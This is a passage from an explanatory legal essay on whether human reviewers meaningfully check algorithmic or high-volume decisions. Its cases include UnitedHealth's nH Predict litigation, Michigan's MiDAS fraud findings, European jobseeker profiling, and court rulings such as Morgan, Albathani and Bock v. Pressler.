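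The hardest case would be a doctor who reads the file, believes the patient needs another two weeks, and refuses because of a target. That doctor has made a decision in the ordinary sense, but not a medical one. The good-faith claim may fit this situation better than a claim based on the contract's literal wording, because the patient paid for a doctor's judgment and the doctor followed the target instead. No judge has ruled on this point in the lawsuit.

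### Why UnitedHealth wanted a narrower search for evidence

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked for discovery in two stages. The first would cover whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care to the patients named in the lawsuit. UnitedHealth would then ask for summary judgment, and wider discovery would follow only if the court denied the request.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected this plan at a hearing on 4 September, and the written order followed four days later in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, she expected two stages to cause delay, duplicated litigation and arguments about which stage each request belonged to.

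The decision matters for an argument about pressure because a single patient's file, even one with a doctor's notes and signature, could look the same whether or not the doctor was free to disagree. Evidence of pressure is more likely to be in staff evaluations, training materials and managers' emails.

### The documents the court ordered in March 2026

The patients asked for seven categories of evidence that UnitedHealth had resisted providing. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the magistrate judge granted every category at least in part and completely denied only the request for UnitedHealth's general valuation, revenue and profits.

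| Category | What UnitedHealth has to provide | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017, and documents analysing nH Predict | Policies for two kinds of facility where it says it doesn't use the tool |
| Development of the tool | Its goals, expected benefits and developers, and whether UnitedHealth meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Data, rules, source code and the underlying medical guidelines |
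| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on using the purchase to address post-hospital claims, and on projected savings | General financial data |
| Investigations | Documents from government investigations of AI tools in post-hospital claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-hospital care | Records of other naviHealth employees |
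| Internal oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People involved | Contact details for the doctors and coordinators behind refusals for 300 patients, and names of those who trained staff to use the tool | Contact details for the thousands of others involved |

The staff incentives are probably the most important category. If naviHealth judged only coordinators on how closely they followed the tool, UnitedHealth could still argue that the doctors were independent. Similar targets for medical directors would badly weaken that defence. The development documents would show what UnitedHealth intended, but a company can design a tool to assist doctors and later discourage them from disagreeing with it.

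None of the seven categories specifically covers caseloads or time per decision, but some of the documents may still mention them, since evaluations often include productivity and training materials may state how long a review should take. The patients' lawyers can also ask the doctors responsible for the 300 patients' refusals what their working day is like.

UnitedHealth separately agreed to provide the number of notices it issued to end coverage. Suppose 122 medical directors worked 150 hours each in a month and issued 10,000 notices (the hours and notices are invented). They would have at most 110 minutes per notice, and less in practice because they also handle cases they approve and patients of other insurers. That much time per notice would defeat an argument based on speed, but it would not refute the allegation about discipline.

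### A rise in refusals after 2019

The magistrate judge ordered records from as far back as 2017 partly because of *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The patients' lawyers cite the report as showing that UnitedHealth refused 8.7% of claims for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The judge considered older records relevant as a baseline for how policies and incentives had changed, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

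The refusal rate rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, which is a large enough increase to need explaining. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the predictions and how much from new reviewers or stricter policies. The pandemic also came between the two years, and naviHealth started in July 2019, so the first figure doesn't come entirely from before the change.

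Inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals could be a useful comparison, because UnitedHealth says naviHealth manages care in both but doesn't use nH Predict there. If refusals rose just as fast there, the tool is unlikely to be the main cause, but if they rose only in skilled nursing facilities, the patients' case would be much stronger. However, the magistrate judge accepted UnitedHealth's statement that it doesn't use the tool in those other facilities and refused the request for their policies, which will make this comparison harder for the patients.

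### What has happened since March 2026

UnitedHealth had until 30 March to hand over the documents. The magistrate judge extended the deadline to 29 April after the company pointed to the volume of data and records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) then granted another short extension.

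The next dispute was over whether members overpaid for their insurance. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers say they did, because UnitedHealth charged for a review process it didn't deliver. Under this theory, the lawyers wouldn't have to prove that each patient needed more care, a requirement that makes it much harder to sue as a class. A patient whose stay ended at the medically right time could still have paid for a doctor's judgment and not received it.

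UnitedHealth wants to use the *filed-rate doctrine* as a defence. The doctrine generally prevents courts from awarding damages on the ground that a price filed with a regulator was too high, and insurers submit their Medicare Advantage bids to the federal agency that runs Medicare. The patients objected that UnitedHealth had raised the defence far too late, but the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that the magistrate judge allowed it on 1 September. The judge decided only whether UnitedHealth could raise the defence. If it succeeds, the patients may have to rely instead on losses that differ from person to person.

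The same ruling gave the patients until 14 October to present their experts and required both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. The earlier timetable, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

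Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar proposed class action in Kentucky, *Barrows v. Humana*. Potter reports that naviHealth also supplied Humana with nH Predict and that the alleged facts are nearly identical. In its *Order* (2026), the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask for class certification and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond.

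Evidence from both lawsuits could help separate the tool's effect on reviewers from the effect of how each insurer managed them. If Humana's reviewers had the same kind of predictions but no 1% target, and departed from them much more often than UnitedHealth's reviewers did for similar patients, that would support the allegation that UnitedHealth's management discouraged disagreement. If reviewers at both companies followed the predictions equally closely, the target may have mattered less than the patients allege.

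## How has human review been tested in decisions on welfare and unemployment benefits?

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency made tens of thousands of fraud findings, some by software alone and others with an investigator involved. When the state rechecked them, it reversed 85% of the findings made by software alone and 44% of those involving an investigator. The investigators probably prevented some mistakes, but they worked under many of the same rules as the software, and more time would not have corrected a bad rule. In Austria and Poland, advisers were free to disagree with a computer's assessment of jobseekers, but Polish staff almost never did.

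### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling from December 2020, describes how it worked:

1. MiDAS flagged a discrepancy between what an employer had reported and what a claimant had reported.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
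3. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the agency's rules treated this as deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said that any mistake was unintentional.
4. MiDAS issued the finding, usually at night. Staff could also issue findings, using the same rules, which the agency called logic trees.
5. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded repayment and a penalty. It could then intercept the claimant's tax refund, and the agency could take part of their wages.

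A finding of fraud required intent, which MiDAS could not assess. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it found that she had committed fraud because she hadn't answered. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had suggested that the software only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. But an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation, so even this version would have made it easier to agree than to disagree. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

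### What the logs showed about who decided

Cahoo and four other claimants sued two companies, CSG and the software company FAST Enterprises, and several agency officials. The companies replied that human examiners had decided at least four of the five cases.

The MiDAS log made it hard to believe that an employee had reviewed some of the cases. The system recorded the word "batch" when it moved a case to the next stage by itself, and an employee's name otherwise. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. But the log showed "batch" beside the final stages, which were only seconds apart and took place between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The judge found it curious that the witness hadn't addressed this.

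The times in Mendyk's log are useful because they concern one person's case and appear next to a record of who acted. The average of 1.2 seconds in the lawsuit against Cigna has neither advantage. However, the log only helps distinguish a machine from a person, and doesn't help determine whether a person who acted had a real choice.

In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appeared beside every relevant entry except one. Davison hadn't answered the questionnaire and testified that she had moved before it arrived. The post office returned a later notice as undeliverable, and she gave the agency her new address in December 2014. The agency didn't resend the questionnaire, but a few weeks later it sent another fraud finding to the new address. Davison appealed late and won in 2017.

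An examiner who had to follow the logic tree would have reached the same result in an hour as in ten seconds, because a missing reply counted as fraud. Extra time could have helped if the examiner had been free to consider the whole file, notice the returned letter and send the questionnaire again.

The judge gave the companies much the same answer, that the logic trees had compelled the results whether an employee or MiDAS issued the findings. The judge also held that the five claimants could sue even if employees had taken part at every step, because they were also complaining about inadequate notice and hearings. The judge was ruling on whether the claimants had a sufficient injury to bring the case, not on whether the companies were liable.

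Cigna's argument that most of the judgment goes into writing the rule is much weaker for MiDAS, because a rule that treats a failure to reply as fraud includes no judgment about why a particular person didn't reply, whereas a coverage policy can reflect a medical judgment about when a test is useful.

### What the state found when it checked again

The most common comparison is between a 93% error rate for fully automated fraud findings and a 44% rate for those with some human involvement, but the two figures come from different stages of Michigan's re-review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% rate when the state had checked only part of the caseload. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying counts, with 20,965 of 22,427 findings wrong. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's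 unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported the final results that August.

| Results published | How the agency made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | By computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 (partial) | With some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
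| August 2017 (final) | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The fairer comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%. If the first 22,427 findings are all among the 40,195, the state reversed about 74% of the rest. Either the first batch had unusually many errors or the reviewers applied a different standard later.

In most of the reversed cases, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency concluded that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The software may often have been right about the overpayment but wrong about intent, the question on which a human examiner should have been most useful.

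The review also left out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved through appeals. The state was checking its own work, though it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

### Why the two groups may differ

Cases were not assigned to the two groups at random, so the gap of 41 percentage points does not measure how much the investigators improved the decisions. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the second group as cases with both staff involvement and contact with the claimant, so people who never replied may have made up a larger share of the first group.

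The state's results could have arisen even if the investigators made no difference. Suppose that, whoever made the decision, 90% of findings against people who didn't reply were wrong, as were 40% of findings against people who did. If 90% of the computer's cases had no reply, 85% of its findings would be wrong. If only 8% of the investigators' cases had no reply, 44% of their findings would be wrong. These invented numbers reproduce the state's results exactly.

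Both the mix of cases and the investigators probably mattered. The state could have separated their effects by comparing similar cases, such as people in each group who hadn't answered the questionnaire.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) breaks down by reason the agency's first 6,872 reversals of fraud findings made with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.

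Someone who earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then loses the job has no wages for the other nine weeks. But averaged over all 13 weeks, those wages come to $400 a week, so it looks as if the person hid income while claiming benefits. An agency notice listed Khadija Cole, another of the five claimants, as earning exactly $733.45 every week for nearly three months. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed the use of such averages to prove that someone had worked.

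Without the reversals for averaging, the reversal rate in this group would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. Most of the errors therefore came from a policy that both staff and software applied. An investigator with more time could have asked the employer for weekly figures, but had little reason to do so while the agency accepted averages.

More time might have helped with some of the rest:

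- In 15% of the reversals, the agency managed to contact the claimant and got information it hadn't had before.
- In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision, so it would have helped to wait.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment, which a careful examiner might have noticed.

Together these make up just over a quarter of the reversals, or about 1,900 people's cases. That is more than one in eight of those reviewed, so careful work mattered. But an auditor who only timed the investigators would have missed the main cause of the errors.

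Government Technology cites a September 2014 report in which CSG said that older cases made up 33% of the agency's workload and that it expected the backlog to continue. The backlog may help explain why the agency wanted automation, but it doesn't show how long an investigator spent on a case.

### How far the MiDAS lawsuits got

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases in August 2015. It later settled a separate federal lawsuit. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), published by the agency, says the settlement wrote the agency's reforms into an agreement. Among other things, the agency would get wage records that it could attribute to particular weeks.

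Cahoo's case was about *due process*, the constitutional rule that the state must give people notice and a fair chance to respond before it takes their property. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the claim continue. At that stage, the court had to accept as true the allegation that no human took part in the fraud findings.

By 2023 the case had changed because the evidence showed that none of the four remaining claimants had lost benefits they were still receiving (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The agency had sent each of them notices and offered several levels of appeal, and it collected money only months or years later. The court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the lawsuit because no clearly established law made those procedures unconstitutional. It didn't decide whether the notices were adequate, and automated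 decision-making was no longer part of the appeal.

The state can satisfy due process with a fair hearing before it collects the money, even if a machine made the first decision. This seems harsh on someone like Davison, since a right to appeal is of little use to a person who doesn't know about the decision.

Claimants did better in the state courts. The agency had demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and intercepted a tax refund before it reviewed the information he had sent and declared its own findings void. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for such a violation of Michigan's constitution. The court ruled on the allegations without deciding whether they were true. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced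 final approval of a $20 million settlement, so there was no trial.

A Michigan statute already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. In a 2021 ruling in Cahoo's case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected FAST's defence that the law at the time had allowed automated decisions. The court considered it clear that MiDAS was not a designated representative. The U.S. Department of Labor had also told the agency in 2015 that an automated system may not make a fraud determination.

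### Austria's scores for jobseekers

Austria's public employment service began developing a system in 2016 to calculate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It was meant to sort people into groups with high, medium and low chances, to help advisers decide who should get support such as training. According to the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), advisers would have had to use the system from 1 January 2021. In its guidance, the service also told them to discuss each person's wishes, career so far and reasons for being unemployed.

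The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020 and demanded a statutory basis for it, according to the *Schlagwort* page on the system at Netzpolitik, a German news site. The authority was concerned, among other things, that advisers would routinely adopt the scores. The Federal Administrative Court reversed the ban that December, and the authority appealed.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores in *SCHUFA*. The Austrian court applied the *SCHUFA* test to the employment service and sent the case back to the lower court.

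On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found no breach of the GDPR. According to Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that studies working conditions, the court confirmed that advisers kept full authority to decide. Under that reasoning, advisers' limited time would not by itself have made the score an automated decision.

A real review requires that the adviser have the power to reject a score, but that power is not enough to meet the 2023 test, which depends on how much the score guides the adviser in practice. An adviser can have full power to reject scores and still follow every one. In Austria, the regulator intervened before the system became compulsory, so there was no record of how advisers used the scores in everyday work under a compulsory system. Any argument that they reviewed scores too quickly would have been a prediction.

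### Polish advisers almost never changed the result

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on answers that an adviser entered into a computer. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could get, and people in the third profile had the fewest options. Advisers could change the profile the computer proposed, but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in 100.

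The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, studied the system. Explanations for the low override rate included advisers' lack of time to consider the result and their fear of trouble with superiors. The second explanation resembles the allegation that UnitedHealth disciplined staff who departed from a prediction. The rate is consistent with both explanations. It could also be low because the computer nearly always chose the right profile, but that seems unlikely for a system that assessed people's prospects from a short questionnaire.

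Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the rules behind the profiles, and in June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the government because a ministerial regulation, instead of a statute, specified the data that job centres collected for profiling. The advisers' speed and override rate were irrelevant to that defect, so the Tribunal didn't have to decide which explanation was right. Parliament could have fixed the defect by putting the same questions into a statute, without giving advisers more time per person. Instead, Poland abandoned the profiles in 2019.

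### Robodebt removed the check

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged income much as Michigan had. It took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while receiving benefits. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, it was largely up to recipients to disprove a debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated only from averaged income.

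In most of these cases, the government had removed the investigation, so there was no reviewer whose speed could be measured. Having an employee click to approve each debt would have made little difference, because to catch the error the employee would have needed to obtain the person's actual fortnightly earnings and have the power to cancel the debt.

### Where review speed fits into each legal argument

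None of these cases was decided on the basis of officials' workload, but workload could matter more under some of the legal arguments than under others. A benefits official who approved 500 fraud findings in an eight-hour day would average one about every 58 seconds.

Review speed has limited value as evidence in a due process challenge. An office that clearly explains each accusation and offers a fair hearing before it takes any money may satisfy the constitution even if its official reviewed the case very quickly. An hour-long review is also no defense if the office sent the explanation to an old address and then seized a tax refund.

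EU data protection law focuses more on the official's part in the decision. One finding every 58 seconds would support the claim that the official simply followed the software, especially if the files were long and the official rarely disagreed with it. But the office could still win if a statute authorised automated decisions and provided adequate safeguards.

An argument about statutory authority depends on the wording of the particular law. Poland lacked the necessary statute, so the challenge there could succeed without any evidence about advisers. Review speed matters much more under Michigan's current law. The *Michigan Employment Security Act* bars the agency from finding fraud based solely on a discrepancy that a computer identified. An employee or agent must "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was intentional.

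The hypothetical official would struggle to meet the first half of that requirement in 58 seconds if the evidence ran to several pages. An official who spent an hour reading the evidence could still fail the second half if the agency's rules required a finding of fraud whenever someone didn't answer a questionnaire.

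## What did courts make of very fast human review before algorithms?

American courts treated fast review differently depending on who the reviewer was. Judges generally refused to infer from speed alone that public officials had not reviewed a case, but one judge ruled against a law firm without a trial when a lawyer had spent four seconds on a debt-collection lawsuit. Today's insurance cases are closer to the debt-collection cases, mainly because the reviewers work for private companies and the other side's lawyers can question them under oath.

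### The Secretary who had not read the evidence

The leading American cases on this question began as a dispute over the cost of selling cattle in Kansas City. A 1921 statute let the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum charges for market agencies, which bought and sold livestock on commission, but only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony and an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument, but the Secretary signed the order. The agencies brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to the department's staff.

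In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". To "hear" here means to consider the evidence and arguments, which can be on paper. Assistants may collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but the official who makes the findings must still "consider and appraise" the evidence behind them. The Court left open whether the Secretary of Agriculture could have handed the whole decision to an assistant, who would then have had to both conduct the hearing and make the order.

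The Secretary had written in the order that it followed "careful consideration of the entire record". The government argued that judges should presume officials to be conscientious, and that making them testify about how carefully they had thought could paralyse their agencies. But the Court did not treat the Secretary's statement as conclusive, because that would let officials meet the statute's conditions "by mere assertion". It let the challengers try to prove their allegation.

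The Secretary had looked at the testimony only to get its drift. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order in 1938 because the agencies had not had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's claims, not because of how the Secretary had read the testimony.

The Secretary then issued a new order for the same period, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him in court about how he had studied the record. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that this questioning should never have happened. Lawyers can't cross-examine judges about how they reached a decision, and the Court gave the same protection to officials who decide cases in a similar way. The Court assumed that such officials are conscientious and can judge a dispute fairly, and nothing in the record suggested otherwise.

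The printed record had 1,340 pages, plus thousands of pages of exhibits. At an assumed 400 words a page, an average reader would need almost 38 hours for the printed pages alone. The Court was satisfied that the Secretary had handled the record much as judges handle large records, and had conferred with the examiner. It did not ask whether he had spent 38 hours on it.

Lawyers call the assumption that officials have done their duty the *presumption of regularity*. It is hard to reconcile with the 1936 ruling, because claimants may prove that an official ignored the evidence but normally can't question the official about it. They need other evidence, such as internal records or an admission about how the agency works. In 1974 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an order of the National Labor Relations Board after learning that members had given their assistants a general authorisation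 to vote for them. The judges found no evidence that the members normally reviewed those votes, and the assistants' speed did not affect the ruling.

### Fifty immigration appeals in a day

Marwan Albathani, a Lebanese Christian, applied for asylum in the United States, saying that members of Hezbollah had beaten and threatened him. An immigration judge did not believe him, so Albathani appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals. On 9 April 2002, a single Board member upheld the result without giving reasons.

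Panels of three members usually decided appeals at the Board of Immigration Appeals. Under a 1999 rule, one member could uphold a decision without an opinion if the result was correct, any errors were harmless, and the issues were either insubstantial or clearly settled by earlier cases. Albathani argued that this left courts unable to tell whether the member had reviewed the case at all.

Immigration groups supported him by citing the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, which found that some Board members signed more than 50 cases on 31 October 2002. In a nine-hour day without a break, that leaves less than 11 minutes per case.

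Judge Lynch (2003), in *Marwan Youssef Albathani v. Immigration and Naturalization Service*, accepted that mistakes in asylum cases can cost lives, and that nobody could have reviewed the record of Albathani's hearing in ten minutes. But the federal appeals court still refused to infer "from these numbers alone" that Board members were skipping the required review. It gave three main reasons:

- Courts also decide some appeals in one line to cope with heavy caseloads.
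- Nobody had shown that the Board was systematically breaking its own rules. The judges said that such evidence would have made this "a different case".
- Any lapse in Albathani's case would have been harmless, because the judges had checked the record themselves and found enough support for the refusal.

The speed figure was also weaker evidence than it looked. It came from a day more than six months after Albathani lost his appeal, so it could show only how a Board member generally worked. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Board's decisions that day ranged from complex asylum cases to simple questions of jurisdiction. If a member spent three minutes on each of 40 simple cases, the rest of the nine hours would allow 42 minutes for each of ten difficult ones. The Justice Department objected that the date on a decision shows when the Board mailed it, not necessarily when a member decided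 it. But members privately did not dispute the pace.

The comparison with courts seems the least convincing of the three reasons. It shows that short orders are common, but not whether the judges who issue them have read the file. The point about harmless error is a good answer to Albathani, whose account had changed several times, but it would not help the Board against an applicant whom the immigration judge had wrongly disbelieved.

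The judges wanted claimants to show evidence of systematic violations, but the people who could best describe the Board's habits were its members, and after *Morgan* claimants' lawyers normally can't question them.

Albathani's supporters had some evidence that Board members were under pressure. In February 2002 the Attorney General proposed cutting the Board from 23 members to 11, and the supporters argued that members who wanted to keep their jobs began to hurry. Similarly, UnitedHealth's staff allegedly risked discipline if they departed from a prediction. Lynch set the supporters' argument aside because the appeal concerned only the 1999 rule.

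Figures from AILA, the American Immigration Lawyers Association, fit that argument. Right after the proposal, the share of the Board's decisions in which one member upheld the ruling without an opinion rose from 10% to over 50%, and a smaller share of decisions favoured the immigrant. A change in results is more informative than a count of signatures, but it isn't conclusive, since the Board may have cleared its weakest appeals first.

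The faster decisions also moved work to the federal appeals courts, where people challenged 183 Board decisions in February 2002 and 844 in March 2003.

### When a lawyer's signature vouches for a review

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bars debt collectors from misleading people, for instance by falsely implying that a letter comes from a lawyer. Courts have held that a lawyer's signature on a collection letter implies that a lawyer has considered the case, so the letter is misleading if no lawyer was meaningfully involved.

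Judge McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, describes how demanding this rule had become. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a debt collection agency's lawyer approved a standard letter and the procedure for sending it. The lawyer's printed signature appeared on about a million letters a year, but the lawyer never saw the individual files, and lost the case. In *Nielson v. Dickerson* (2002), the lawyer looked at nearly every account, perhaps for a few seconds each. This was still not enough, because the lawyer only checked the client's data for gaps and errors and made no independent judgment about the debt.

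Daniel Bock's case extended the rule from letters to lawsuits. Midland Funding had bought Bock's credit card debt of about $8,000 and hired the New Jersey law firm Pressler and Pressler to collect it. The firm's computers and non-lawyer staff checked the data for problems such as a bankruptcy or a wrong address, then filled in a standard complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. A lawyer, Ralph Gulko, saw the draft on one screen and a summary of the data on another. He typed "GD", for "good", to sign the complaint and send it for filing.

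Gulko reviewed 673 complaints on 20 October 2011 and approved 663. The firm's computer records showed that Bock's file had been open for four seconds. At that pace, all 673 would have taken 45 minutes. An eight-hour day would have allowed at most 43 seconds per complaint on average. The judge didn't have to estimate the review time from the daily total, because the records covered Bock's own file and the firm accepted them.

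McNulty held that a signed complaint misleads the debtor unless the lawyer has done two things before signing it:

1. The lawyer must have drafted the complaint or reviewed it carefully.
2. The lawyer must have made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support the claim.

Gulko had done neither. The judge did not set a minimum time, but wrote that whatever reasonable review may be, "a four-second scan is not it".

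Speed was only part of the evidence. Nobody at the firm had looked at Bock's agreement with the bank or at the document that transferred the debt to Midland, although the complaint began by stating that Midland owned the account. Studying the two screens for longer would not have told Gulko whether that was true. The judge would have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had learned what those documents contained in some other way. The checks by computers and other staff did not make up for this, since they mostly covered basic data and involved no lawyer.

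A large caseload alone has also not been enough to sustain this kind of claim. In *Richardson v. Midland Funding* (2013), a Maryland judge dismissed the claim even though the lawyer was listed in roughly 11,668 other collection cases, because the complaint contained too little about what the lawyer did and how the firm reviewed its cases.

### Did the *Bock* ruling last?

Pressler appealed, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission backed Bock. They argued that four seconds was not enough "under any conceivable standard", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015).

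The appeals court never decided that question. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, Judge Rendell (2016) sent the case back for the lower court to decide first whether Bock had suffered a concrete injury and so had standing to sue. Pressler argued that Bock had not, because he did not deny owing the money and had settled the collection lawsuit for $3,000 with a lawyer's help.

In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, McNulty (2017) rejected that argument and restored the $1,000 judgment. On this view, debtors have a right not to be misled about whether the other side's lawyer reviewed the claim, even though they have no right to the review itself. A debtor who believes that a lawyer has found the claim sound may hire a lawyer or accept a poor settlement.

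This part of the ruling is less secure than the part about review. In 2023 the same appeals court rejected a similar theory of "informational injury" in another case under the Act (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *For Your Information Third Circuit Rejects Article III Standing*, 2023). That plaintiff had standing for a different reason, but the court told the trial judge to reconsider whether she could represent a class. A group of debtors who all received the same four-second review might therefore have to show how it harmed each of them.

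### Two other tests of mass signing

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau itself also acted against high-volume law firms. It reached a consent decree with Pressler over the involvement of the firm's lawyers in lawsuits, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* (2017). The Bureau sued the Georgia firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, which later settled.

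In 2018 the bureau lost a case against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm that sent collection letters on its letterhead. The firm's lawyers generally did not review each account before a letter went out, but after a trial the judge found that they had been meaningfully involved in the collection process as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with *Clomon*, where the lawyer's approval of the procedure was not enough. The Ohio ruling is more helpful to an organisation whose experts design the rules and leave individual cases to a routine.

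To repossess a home through the courts, mortgage companies often had to file an affidavit in which an employee swore to know the facts of the loan. The 2010 foreclosure scandal revealed that employees were signing these affidavits in bulk without checking the records. One GMAC Mortgage employee testified to signing as many as 10,000 documents a month, which leaves less than a minute for each in 160 working hours. Several large companies suspended foreclosures, and in 2012 five of them agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

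The employees' testimony was better evidence than their signing speed, although the speed made the practice look absurd. An employee who admits to not checking the records swore falsely in the affidavit, however long the signing took.

### Why similar figures led to opposite results

The most important difference between *Albathani* and *Bock* was probably what the claimants could find out. Bock's lawyers questioned Gulko under oath and obtained the firm's logs and a description of its procedure. By the time the judge considered the four seconds, both sides agreed on what Gulko had looked at and what nobody had looked at. Albathani's lawyers had a newspaper's count from a different day, and they faced the presumption of regularity, which doesn't protect a private law firm.

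The legal wrong was different too. Bock complained that Pressler had misled him about a lawyer's involvement, so owing the money did not defeat his claim. Albathani wanted the court to overturn a decision, and the judges could ask whether a better review would have changed it. A nominal review can therefore be unlawful in a case like Bock's even if the result was right, and make no difference in a case like Albathani's.

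What the signature certified mattered less than it might seem, because in both settings it implied some review. A lawyer who signs a complaint in New Jersey certifies that there has been a reasonable inquiry. The 1999 rule allowed the Board member's order only if the member had determined that the result was correct.

The Board had a better lawful explanation for its speed than Pressler did. The rule was meant for appeals that one person could decide quickly, and an immigration judge had already held a hearing and given reasons. Pressler argued that collection cases are simple and that its forms and computers made them simpler still. This explained why a complaint was ready to sign in seconds, but it did not show when a lawyer had made the inquiry.

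### Which cases do today's disputes resemble?

The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth resemble *Bock* in most respects. The reviewers are private employees, the companies promised that medical staff would make the decisions, and the patients' lawyers have a chance to question the reviewers in discovery. UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans are part of a public programme, but a judge has still ordered the company to identify doctors behind its refusals.

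The UnitedHealth patients claim they paid for a review they did not get, which is especially close to Bock's claim. But they are suing over a broken contract rather than a deceptive signature, so *Bock* is useful to them as an example of how to weigh evidence but does not decide their case.

*Nielson* and *Bock* are also relevant to Cigna's defence that its doctors only needed to compare codes with a coverage policy. In both cases the judges treated checking data for errors as clerical work, not professional judgment. Cigna can reply that its policies already contain the medical judgment, much as the Ohio firm's lawyers had helped to run the collection process. The better comparison depends on whether the plan or the statute requires a doctor to judge each claim. The judge who let part of the Cigna lawsuit continue read both as requiring a real decision by a professional. The evidence against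 Cigna is also at an earlier stage, because its 1.2-second figure is disputed, whereas Gulko's four seconds were accepted by both sides.

European data protection cases don't exactly fit either line of American cases, because the GDPR covers both public bodies and companies, but they are much closer to *Bock*. When Uber failed to explain what its risk team had done, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not presume that the team had done its job.

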